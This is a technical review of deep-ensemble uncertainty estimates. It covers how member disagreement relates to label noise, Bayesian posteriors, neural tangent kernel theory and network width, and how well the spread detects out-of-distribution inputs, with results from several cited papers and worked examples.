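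Two of Nakkiran and Bansal's findings suggest that the members of a deep ensemble mislabel different test images, even though they all memorize the same noisy labels. In some of their experiments, new seeds had much the same effect as new training sets. Deep ensembles also came much closer to the best rule than their members did, especially with noisy labels, and voting could not have helped if every member had mislabelled the same cats. But their evidence that repeated training reproduces the label distribution for each individual image is only preliminary, and most members may well mislabel a cat that resembles several mislabelled ones in the training set.

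*The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a related effect during training. Networks learn each correctly labelled example at about the same time, but learn mislabelled ones at different times, and this disagreement helps identify the wrong labels.

The amount of noise in the spread therefore depends on how long the members train. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, a network stopped early had fitted less of the noise in its training labels and reproduced correspondingly less of it on new images. A member that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 for every cat has learned the label noise as a probability. That noise is correctly counted in the predicted noise and adds nothing to the spread.

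### Tests on noisy and ambiguous labels

When a dataset has several human labels per image, uncertainty estimates can be checked against real ambiguity. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses FERPlus, a set of face images in which several annotators labelled each expression. The ensemble's members trained on a single label per face, with no information about how much the annotators disagreed. On test faces, the rank correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.586 for the epistemic estimate. For identifying the most disputed faces, the aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of 0.897 and the epistemic estimate 0.861, where AUROC is the chance that a disputed face scores higher than an undisputed one.

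The aleatoric estimate was reliably but only slightly better. A user who sent the faces with the highest epistemic uncertainty for more labelling would mostly send faces that people disagree about. Memorized noise may be only part of the reason, since ambiguous expressions could also be harder to learn. The correlation is higher than the maximum of 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, perhaps because facial expressions are more ambiguous than photographs of objects.

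In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024, revised February 2026), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the training labels and retrained their ensembles each time. This raised the noise without changing the images. They then computed the correlation between the average epistemic estimate and the error rate across the noise levels. The correlation would be zero if the noise did not affect the estimate.

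| Ensemble | Epistemic estimate | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | mutual information | 0.312 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | mutual information | 0.015 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | variance-based split | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | KL divergence between pairs of members | 0.687 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from one pretrained network | mutual information | 0.985 |

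The second row is the best evidence that noise need not affect the spread, and de Jong and colleagues conclude that mutual information can isolate epistemic uncertainty in a large ensemble trained from scratch. The result isn't decisive, because a measure that rises under moderate noise and falls under heavy noise can have a linear correlation near zero. Mutual information has to fall when heavy noise pushes the members' average entropy towards the maximum possible total entropy, and on CIFAR-10 it did fall once all the labels were random. The other two measures responded strongly to noise in the same ImageNet experiment.

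Zero is also a demanding standard, because noisier labels do make a fitted model less certain, as the formula for linear regression showed. The fine-tuned ensemble's result is harder to justify. Its three members started from the same pretrained weights and disagreed very little, but their disagreement rose and fell almost exactly with the noise. Practitioners who start from a pretrained network, as many now do, should be especially cautious about treating a rise in spread as a sign that they need more data.

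## Whether the spread is a Bayesian posterior or a measure of model size

Many researchers interpret the spread of a deep ensemble as Bayesian posterior uncertainty about the network's weights. If they are right, the spread measures more than seed variance, because posterior variance also covers bias and data variance. Other results link the spread to the size of the member networks, with wider networks having a smaller spread even without more data.

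The posterior variance for the shrunken average includes both data variance and expected squared bias. A Bayesian would shrink the average by the same factor of 0.8 if they believed, before seeing the ten labels, that the true mean came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.4. Their posterior variance would be 1/(10 + 1/0.4) = 0.08. This is the sum of the data variance, 0.064, and the squared bias averaged over the prior, 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.016. So if the prior is right, the posterior variance equals the expected reducible error, leaving seed error aside. But the true mean in the example is 2, more than three prior standard deviations from zero, and the actual squared bias is 0.16, ten times the average over the prior.

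A Gaussian process extends this kind of belief from one number to a whole function. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Someone who then observes the function without noise at the training inputs X has this posterior variance at a new input x:

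k(x,x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,x)

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part of it that the observations remove.

### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian prediction averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that a deep ensemble approximates this average. Training on log loss with a penalty on large weights searches for weights with high posterior probability, since the penalized loss is the negative log of that probability, up to a constant. A neural network's posterior has many peaks, or modes, and different random starts lead to different ones. Five networks from five modes may approximate the average better than many samples around one mode.

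The weak point of the Bayesian interpretation is that it treats modes of the posterior as samples from it. An ensemble weights each mode by how often training ends there, which need not match its posterior probability, and ignores how broad each mode is. If there is only one mode, as in linear regression with more examples than coefficients, every member reaches the same solution, so the spread is zero even though the posterior variance is not.

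*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) connects ensembles to a different Bayesian procedure, in which the data also determine the prior. Such a connection could hold if the prior gave probability 1/M to each of an ensemble's M networks and all M fit the training labels equally well. The posterior would then also give each network probability 1/M, so the ensemble's average would be the exact Bayesian prediction and its spread would be a posterior variance by construction. However, nobody could have written down that prior before training, so calling the spread a posterior variance is not in itself a reason to expect it to match the reducible error.

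### What infinitely wide networks do

In the limit of infinite width, the question has an exact answer for networks trained on squared error. It depends on two kernels.

At its random starting weights, a very wide network's output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so the function it computes before training, g₀, is a draw from a Gaussian process. The kernel of that process is usually written K. The other kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that at infinite width Θ is the same for every seed and stays constant during training.

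Training until the network fits every label then produces the function

g(x) = g₀(x) + Q (y − g₀(X)), with Q = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹

where y is the list of training labels. In words, the network starts from its random function, and training corrects the errors at the training inputs and spreads those corrections to x with the weights Q. Rearranged, the prediction is Qy, which every member shares, plus g₀(x) − Q g₀(X), which differs from seed to seed. The variance over seeds is therefore

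K(x,x) + Q K(X,X) Qᵀ − 2 Q K(X,x)

whereas the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the same kernel K is

K(x,x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,x)

Both the spread and the posterior variance are expected squared errors from estimating g₀(x) as a weighted sum of g₀'s values at the training inputs. The spread is the error when the weights are Q, and the posterior variance is the smallest error that any weights can achieve. The spread is therefore never smaller than the posterior variance, and they are equal only if Θ leads to the same weights as K, for example because one kernel is a multiple of the other. For ordinary networks, neither kernel is a multiple of the other. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, conclude that a standard wide ensemble trained on squared error has no interpretation as a posterior.

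Neither formula contains the labels, so replacing every training label with a random number would change the predictions but not the spread or the posterior variance at any input. For the Gaussian process, this follows from the assumption that the kernel is right and the noise is known. The ensemble's spread doesn't depend on the labels either, even though no one has made that assumption for it. The size of the spread also depends on the scale of the random starting function, as in Young's linear model.

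### Restoring a posterior with a fixed random function

He and colleagues trace the mismatch to the layers of the network. The final layer's weights contribute exactly K to the tangent kernel, and the earlier layers contribute the rest, Θ − K. Training updates all the layers, so it spreads corrections according to Θ, but the starting function varies only according to K.

One remedy, which Lee et al. noted in 2019, is to train only the final layer. This gives exact samples from the posterior with kernel K, but leaves the earlier layers untrained. He et al. instead add to each member a random function with covariance Θ − K that stays fixed during training. They build it by drawing a second set of starting weights, setting its final layer to zero, and multiplying the rest by the gradient of the network's output at its own starting weights. This adds negligible computation. The combined starting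 function then has kernel Θ, so Q becomes the best set of weights for guessing it, and in the infinite-width limit each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior with kernel Θ.

For example, suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and one new input. Let K be 1 at each input and 0.6 between them, and let Θ be 2 at each input and 0.8 between them. Then Q is 0.4.

| Ensemble | Average prediction | Variance over seeds |
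|---|---|---|
| Only the final layer trained | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 |
| Standard deep ensemble | 0.4 | 1 + 0.4² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
| With the added random function | 0.4 | 2 − 0.8²/2 = 1.68 |

He and colleagues prove that the three variances always come in this order. Adding the function makes the ensemble less confident but does not change its average prediction.

All of this assumes noiseless labels. For noisy labels they use randomized priors, which Osband and colleagues introduced to deep reinforcement learning in 2018, though related methods in astrophysics are older. Each member starts from its own draw from the prior, adds fresh random noise to its copy of the labels, and is penalized for moving away from its starting point. In the shrunken-average example, a member's estimate would be 0.8 times the average of its noisier labels plus 0.2 times its starting value. With the labels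 held fixed, the variance over seeds is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the posterior variance. Unlike a deep ensemble, this method imitates the effect of drawing another training set, through the added noise, and represents ignorance of the truth, through the random starting value.

The method is exact only for models that are linear in their weights. Very wide networks behave almost linearly during training, but without the extra function their outputs at initialization have covariance K instead of Θ, so randomized priors alone give the wrong variance.

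He and colleagues compared the ensembles on several tasks. On a curve with 20 training points in two clusters, only the ensemble with the added function matched the exact posterior with kernel Θ, and the others were overconfident away from the clusters. For flight delays, they trained on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and tested on later ones. The modified ensembles were slightly worse than standard ones on the flights that came next, but they deteriorated less on flights further in the future.

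The largest difference appeared when ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on both digits and letters, with every answer on a letter counted as wrong. Among predictions made with at least 60 percent confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15 percent lower than the others, but they made about 0.2 percent more errors on the digits. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers showed no clear difference. A correct posterior for the kernel Θ is useful only to the extent that Θ describes the problem, and He and colleagues say they cannot predict in general when the extra caution will help.

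### Two sources of spread in networks of finite width

In a real network, the tangent kernel at the start of training also varies with the seed. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the spread this adds from the spread caused by noise in the starting function, which is the only source at infinite width. Noise in the starting kernel makes members extend their corrections to new inputs in different ways.

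If the starting function is zero, a member's prediction is Qy, where Q now depends on the seed, so the spread between members depends on the labels y. Doubling every label doubles the differences between members and quadruples the variance due to kernel noise, but does not change the variance due to the starting function. The kernel-noise part shrinks in proportion to 1/width, as do the terms in which the two sources interact. Kobayashi and colleagues proved this scaling only for networks with one hidden layer, in a regime where training stays close to linear. In experiments on 100 images, networks with up to five layers showed the same scaling.

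They also found ways to remove each source from an ordinary network.

- To remove the starting function, subtract the untrained network's output from the trained network's output, both during training and afterwards.
- To remove kernel noise, start every member from the same weights, subtract their common starting function, and add the output of a different untrained network for each member.

These results are for ensembles of five, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST or on CIFAR-10. The AUROC columns show how well the variance identifies unfamiliar images, which are pictures of clothing for the MNIST ensembles and house numbers (SVHN) or scenes (LSUN) for the CIFAR-10 ensembles.

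| Ensemble | MNIST accuracy | AUROC, clothing | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.974 | 62.7% | 0.557 | 0.884 |
| Without the starting function | 94.4% | 0.924 | 57.0% | 0.554 | 0.791 |
| Without kernel noise | 97.5% | 0.988 | 58.8% | 0.455 | 0.864 |

No single source of spread works best in every case. On MNIST, removing kernel noise improved both accuracy and detection. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensemble was best in every column, and the ensemble without kernel noise was worse than chance at detecting house numbers. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, removing the starting function raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.516 to 0.562 but lowered it for scenes from 0.789 to 0.691.

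Kobayashi and colleagues then tried a Wide ResNet, a much larger network that lies well outside their theory. They report that ensembles of eight networks detected most kinds of unfamiliar images better without the starting function. But they counted an improvement as significant at p < 0.2, a lenient threshold, and some differences were tiny. For example, when networks trained on CIFAR-10 with log loss had to detect CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.830 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.831 without the starting function.

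The variances from the two sources also do not sum to the variance of the ordinary ensemble. On the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average variance was 0.44 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.11 without the starting function and 1.32 without kernel noise, so removing kernel noise tripled the variance. In an ordinary network, the starting function and the kernel come from the same weights, so their effects are correlated and can partly cancel. The approximation may also be poor at this width.

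### The spread as the effect of adding capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) argue in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that the spread measures how much the predictions would change if the members were larger. This interpretation involves no uncertainty about the data. Their argument concerns random-feature regressors, networks with one hidden layer in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights are trained.

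1. Draw D random features. Each is a fixed function of the input, for example the larger of zero and a random linear function, which is what a standard ReLU unit computes. A member's prediction is a weighted sum of its features.
2. Use more features than there are training examples, D > N, so that the model is overparameterized. Gradient descent that starts from zero then finds the smallest set of output weights that fits the labels exactly.
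3. Let D grow without limit. The average product of the features at two inputs converges to a kernel k, and the prediction converges to h(x) = k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ y. This function is the same for every seed.
4. Return to a finite D. Split each feature's value at x into a part that is linear in its values at the training inputs and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. The linear part contributes exactly h(x) to the prediction, and the remainder contributes an error that depends on the seed.
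5. If these errors average to zero over seeds, an infinitely large ensemble predicts h(x), just as a single infinitely wide model does. The variance of the members around their average is then their expected squared distance from the infinitely wide model.

The fifth step is exact when the remainder has mean zero and is independent of the features at the training inputs, as it is for Gaussian features. Dern and colleagues state that the errors also average to zero in general, provided that the features do not take extreme values too often and always allow an exact fit, but this cannot be quite right. Suppose the only training input has label 1, each feature equals 1 or 2 there with equal probability, and the same feature equals 1 or 8, respectively, at the new input. To get a member's prediction, multiply each feature's two values, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared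 features at the training input. An infinitely wide model predicts 8.5/2.5 = 3.4, but models with two features predict 2.95 on average.

The gap shrinks quickly, to about 0.003 at 200 features. That agrees with their experiments, in which the average of 10,000 models with 200 features each was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model. The equivalence and the interpretation of the spread are therefore good approximations for wide models, because the squared gap shrinks faster than the variance.

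For Gaussian features there is a simple formula. If v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel k, then

spread at x = v(x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

where ‖h‖² = yᵀ k(X,X)⁻¹ y measures how large and how uneven the fitted function has to be to pass through the labels. The factor that multiplies v(x) is the same at every input. The spread therefore ranks inputs exactly as the posterior variance would, which is all that a user needs who wants to pick out the least certain predictions.

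With N = 6 training examples, raising the number of features from 200 to 400 changes the denominator from 193 to 393 and cuts the spread by about half, even though the training examples and v(x) stay the same. Doubling all the labels quadruples the spread, also without changing v(x). An error bar based on this spread would mainly reflect the number of features the modeller chose.

With ReLU features, the spread can even fail to rank inputs by their posterior variance. A ReLU unit on a one-dimensional input has only a slope and an offset, so its values at several training inputs can determine its value elsewhere. The remainder in step four is then uncorrelated with those values but not independent of them, and the factor that multiplies v(x) can change between inputs. Dern and colleagues give a small example in which two inputs have the same posterior variance but spreads in the ratio 16 to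 9. In simulations with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the spread and the posterior variance had visibly different shapes across inputs. The mismatch recurred with other seeds, with two-dimensional inputs and with a smoother activation function.

The model's greatest limitation is that training starts from zero output weights. Every member therefore starts as the zero function, so all of the spread comes from kernel noise, which fades as the width grows. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble start from nonzero functions, and the infinite-width formula shows that these contribute to the spread no matter how wide the members are. Only the part of the spread that would disappear in a wider network can measure the effect of adding capacity.

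This may explain a result that puzzled Dern and colleagues. They trained real three-layer networks on 12,000 housing records. As the theory predicts, ensembles had about the same test error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. Also as predicted, once the members were overparameterized, their average came close to the large network's prediction. (Abe and colleagues had already linked the spread to the gains from larger networks in 2022.) The theory also says that large ensembles and large single networks should vary about equally, but two large ensembles made more similar errors than two large single networks did. Dern and colleagues suspect that large networks are less stable to train. Noise from the starting function would have the same effect, because averaging many members reduces it and widening one network does not.

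The theory is also limited to regression with little or no regularization, the features never adapt to the data, and most of the simulations used only 6 or 12 training points.

### Spread that shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested the Bayesian reading on ordinary classifiers. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data and rise with more parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, varied the width and the number of training images, and measured mutual information on test images.

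On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest where it was expected to peak, in large networks trained on few images. An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks showed part of the same pattern, with mutual information rising as data were added, up to about a thousand training images. Monte Carlo dropout gave broadly similar results to the ensembles of small networks. The larger networks were no less accurate than the smaller ones, so a loss of accuracy does not explain why mutual information fell as the networks grew.

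It is doubtful that uncertainty must rise with the number of parameters. In a Gaussian-process limit, the posterior variance settles at a fixed value as the width grows. But Kobayashi and colleagues and Dern and colleagues would both predict that the part of the spread due to kernel noise falls with width. The low values with little data resemble those Wimmer and colleagues found for their smallest training sets, and are harder to explain by width alone. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks trained on few images probably also took fewer training steps, and their predictions may have had less time to diverge.

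The fall impaired out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10. When large networks were trained on few images, mutual information was lower on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 test images, and its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was below 0.5. The authors could not explain why the same thing happened with small networks trained on many images. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many images.

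Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation based on averaging. When the members of a larger ensemble are themselves ensembles, each has already averaged away most of its seed variance, so they hardly disagree with one another. Kirsch grouped 24 CIFAR-10 networks into ensembles of increasing size, up to two of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them collapsed, and its AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly declined.

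Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble of narrower ones, because each layer sums over many units. Disagreement would then cancel out inside each network before it reached the output. Kirsch links this to tangent-kernel theory by saying that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, but that holds only if the starting function is zero. Otherwise the formula for infinite width gives a positive variance, so for networks trained on squared error the spread should fall to a floor above zero as width grows. In the full MNIST experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, with layers 1,024 units wide, the average variance was 0.08 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.01 without the starting function, which suggests that the floor can make up most of the spread.

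A smaller spread can still be useful. When Kirsch widened networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell on both digits and clothing, and the gap between the two averages narrowed, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. A threshold chosen for one width would have failed at another, so anyone who changes the size of the members has to set it again.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by learning ten masks for one wide MNIST network. Each mask kept some of the weights and dropped the rest, and the training rewarded masks that differed from one another and still fitted the training images. The resulting networks had nearly as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the same width. Because the procedure selects for different masks, this is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it sounds. Kirsch accepts that it does not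 prove that averaging causes the collapse. The extracted ensemble was also no better as a detector, since the entropy of the original network's prediction separated clothing from digits better than the entropy of the ten networks' average prediction.

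## Using the spread to detect unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, so a network trained only on cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other. Many engineers therefore use the spread of a deep ensemble to flag unfamiliar inputs, assuming that members disagree more about inputs unlike their training data. The spread can greatly underestimate the reducible error and still work for this purpose, as long as it is larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

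### The procedure

1. Train the ensemble, and keep a validation set of familiar inputs that the members have not seen.
2. Compute the spread at each validation input, usually as mutual information.
3. Choose a threshold from these values. At the 95th percentile, the alarm will go off for about 5 percent of familiar inputs.
4. Compute the spread at each new input, and flag the input if the spread reaches the threshold.

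*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* sets thresholds from validation quantiles in this way. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but without them it cannot show how many the alarm will miss. To test detection, researchers add inputs from another dataset to the familiar test inputs and compute the AUROC for telling the two groups apart. The AUROC covers all thresholds, so it does not depend on the choice in step 3.

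*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways inputs can be unfamiliar. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels, as when a photograph of a cat is blurred. Semantic shift brings in new classes, so every label the classifier can give them is wrong. Researchers call new classes near out-of-distribution (OOD) if they resemble the known ones and far OOD if they are more distinct. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox would be near OOD and an airplane far OOD.

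### Why unfamiliar inputs should cause disagreement

The usual argument for the spread as a detector has five premises:

1. All members fit the same training labels, so they agree at the training inputs.
2. A network's output changes gradually between similar inputs, so members also agree at new inputs that resemble the training data.
3. Far from the training data, the training loss does not constrain the predictions, so they depend on the seed.
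4. Different seeds lead to clearly different predictions there.
5. Little else makes members disagree, so the spread is low at familiar inputs.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) observe in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that demonstrations of this argument tend to use low-dimensional toy data. In high dimensions, the second premise depends on what "resemble" means, because two images that look unrelated to a person can still produce similar internal representations in a network. The fourth premise does not follow from the third, because members that share an architecture and a training method may extrapolate in the same way even where the data do not constrain their predictions. The fifth is false wherever labels are noisy or classes overlap, as the experiments on disputed facial expressions showed.

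### The early evidence

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. On letters, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added members, and it rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which remained highly confident about some letters. The members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked less like digits. The entropy results were similar when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, and when they trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other classes.

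These results fit the argument but do not test it directly, because the entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. It can rise because the members disagree or because each member's own prediction is uncertain.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, then ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, report that deep ensembles in this comparison were less overconfident on shifted data than other methods and kept their accuracy and calibration better. This result helped make ensembles the standard choice for safety-critical work. But calibration under shift is a property of the averaged prediction, so the comparison did not test the spread either.

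### How ensembles compare in 2026

The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues scores each method by its own epistemic estimate, which for a deep ensemble of ten networks is mutual information. For ImageNet, the near datasets are SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and NINCO, a hand-checked set of images with no ImageNet objects. The far datasets are iNaturalist, which shows plants and animals, and Textures. For CIFAR-10, the near dataset is CIFAR-100, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. These are average AUROCs over three runs:

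| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
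| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by one constant, fitted on held-out data. Deep deterministic uncertainty trains one network, fits a Gaussian to each class's internal representations, and flags images whose representations have low density under these Gaussians. A posterior network also estimates the density of representations, but learns it during training.

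The ensemble beats the single network in every column, but by only 0.006 on near-OOD images for ImageNet, where temperature scaling gains more with almost no extra compute. The ImageNet gain may be small partly because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where the members were trained from scratch, the gain on near-OOD images was 0.029.

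The last two rows use the same trained networks. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class and considers every distribution within those limits. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among these distributions. Since this score does better in all four columns, the members' predictions must contain information about unfamiliarity that mutual information does not capture.

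Other measures of spread do worse than mutual information. When Hofman and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the members' probabilities, the ensemble's AUROC on NINCO fell from 0.849 to 0.787. Averaged over the two near datasets, the variance scored 0.746, lower than the single network's score. A measure based on the members' top classes did even worse on most datasets, because it is zero whenever all members choose the same class, which they usually do even on unfamiliar images.

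The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty. With mutual information, the ensemble scored higher on NINCO, a near dataset, than on either far dataset (0.825 and 0.815). It scored much lower on SSB-hard (0.717).

An AUROC of 0.82 is also less useful in practice than it may sound. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar inputs catches about 36 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, that threshold flags about 36 of them, along with 495 familiar inputs.

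Outside these benchmarks, the spread is sometimes clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained a five-member ensemble on records of intensive-care patients and treated newborns as unfamiliar. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the probability of the top class. This result comes from a single ensemble, so it is unknown how much the gap would change with different random seeds.

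Some papers report the ratio of the average spread on unfamiliar inputs to the average on familiar ones. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the mutual information of a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 was 3.2 times higher on CIFAR-10 images. These ratios can mislead, because a few extreme values can raise an average without separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In the hospital experiment, the variance of the probabilities had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC.

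### Equally unsure members disagree equally

Abe and colleagues directly tested whether the spread responds to unfamiliar data. They trained five networks for each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then evaluated them on shifted test sets with the same classes. Some sets contained new photographs collected by the original procedure, one (CINIC-10) took its images from another source, and others added blur, fog or similar corruptions.

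They measured spread as the variance of the members' probabilities, and each member's own uncertainty with the quadratic measure U. As others had found, the spread tended to be higher on shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images for which the members' average uncertainty was the same, the spread was nearly the same too. It differed by about 1 percent in their main examples. Elsewhere the difference was mostly a few percent or statistically insignificant, with scattered exceptions, such as one architecture on images with the heaviest random noise. They found the same result using mutual information.

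A short calculation shows why this matters for detection. Let a be the members' average uncertainty at an input and s the spread. The best possible detector based on a and s ranks inputs by how much likelier this pair of values is for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones:

p(a, s | unfamiliar) / p(a, s | familiar) = [p(a | unfamiliar) / p(a | familiar)] × [p(s | a, unfamiliar) / p(s | a, familiar)]

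If s has the same distribution in both groups once a is fixed, the last factor is 1 and the best detector does not use s. The spread alone can still detect unfamiliar inputs, but only because it tends to rise and fall with a.

A Gaussian process behaves differently. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied along the line, and examined its predictions between −5 and 0, where it had no training data. The posterior variance was much higher there than between 0 and 5, even when they compared inputs with equal noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not true posterior samples, and they advise caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

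The ensembles did react to unfamiliar images, since their members' average uncertainty rose on shifted data. That average is not a pure measure of noise because it includes part of the epistemic uncertainty, so holding it fixed removes some of the effect that the comparison was meant to find. Their result does show that, on these datasets, disagreement between members adds no signal beyond what the individual members already provide.

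### The spread as the gain from averaging

Abe and colleagues also offer an account of what the spread measures. It rests on the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label y, again written in ones and zeros. Write member m's error as

pₘ − y = (pₘ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

where p̄ is the averaged prediction. Square both sides and average over the M members. The cross term contains the average of pₘ − p̄, which is zero, so

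(1/M) Σ ‖pₘ − y‖² = ‖p̄ − y‖² + (1/M) Σ ‖pₘ − p̄‖²

The last term is the spread. Hence

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = spread

(The main text of the paper prints the difference on the left with its sign reversed, which would make the spread negative. The appendix derives it correctly.)

For example, suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the first class occurs, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.5, with an average of 0.26. The averaged prediction (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.18, which is 0.08 lower. If the second class occurs, the members' scores average 1.06 and the ensemble scores 0.98, again 0.08 lower. The spread equals the reduction in Brier score from averaging at this input, whichever label is correct, but it does not indicate the size of the remaining error, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

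Abe and colleagues then compared this gain with the gain from a larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had almost the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 and on the newer photographs of CIFAR-10.1. Image by image, their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. These correlations are high partly because both improvements are measured from the same small network, so any better model gains a lot on images that the small network gets badly wrong. In a more informative comparison with controls, the gains of the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as those of two ensembles or two single networks of matching accuracy.

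They infer that the spread estimates how much improvement to expect from a larger network, an idea that Dern and colleagues later developed into a theory. On this account, a better model of the same kind would predict something different for an unfamiliar image if the spread is high, but not if it is low.

The same comparison qualifies the earlier findings on robustness. Across many architectures, a single network's error on familiar data closely predicts its error on shifted data. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles follow the same pattern as single networks, for log loss and Brier score as well as for error. An ensemble is more reliable under shift than one of its members because it is a better model overall, and a single network of equal quality would be about as reliable. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a model, since it is not always easy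 to train a single network that performs as well.

### An ensemble of detectors

The datasets in that study contained no new classes, but Xia and Bouganis did test new classes. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine unfamiliar datasets, which ranged from ImageNet classes similar to the training ones to colon tissue images and pure noise. They compared mutual information with scores that do not use disagreement between the networks. One was energy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is high when no class has a large logit.

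| Score | Average AUROC | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

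On average, mutual information was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of a single network. The ensemble improved detection, but almost all of the improvement came from the networks' average entropy, which doesn't measure how much they disagree.

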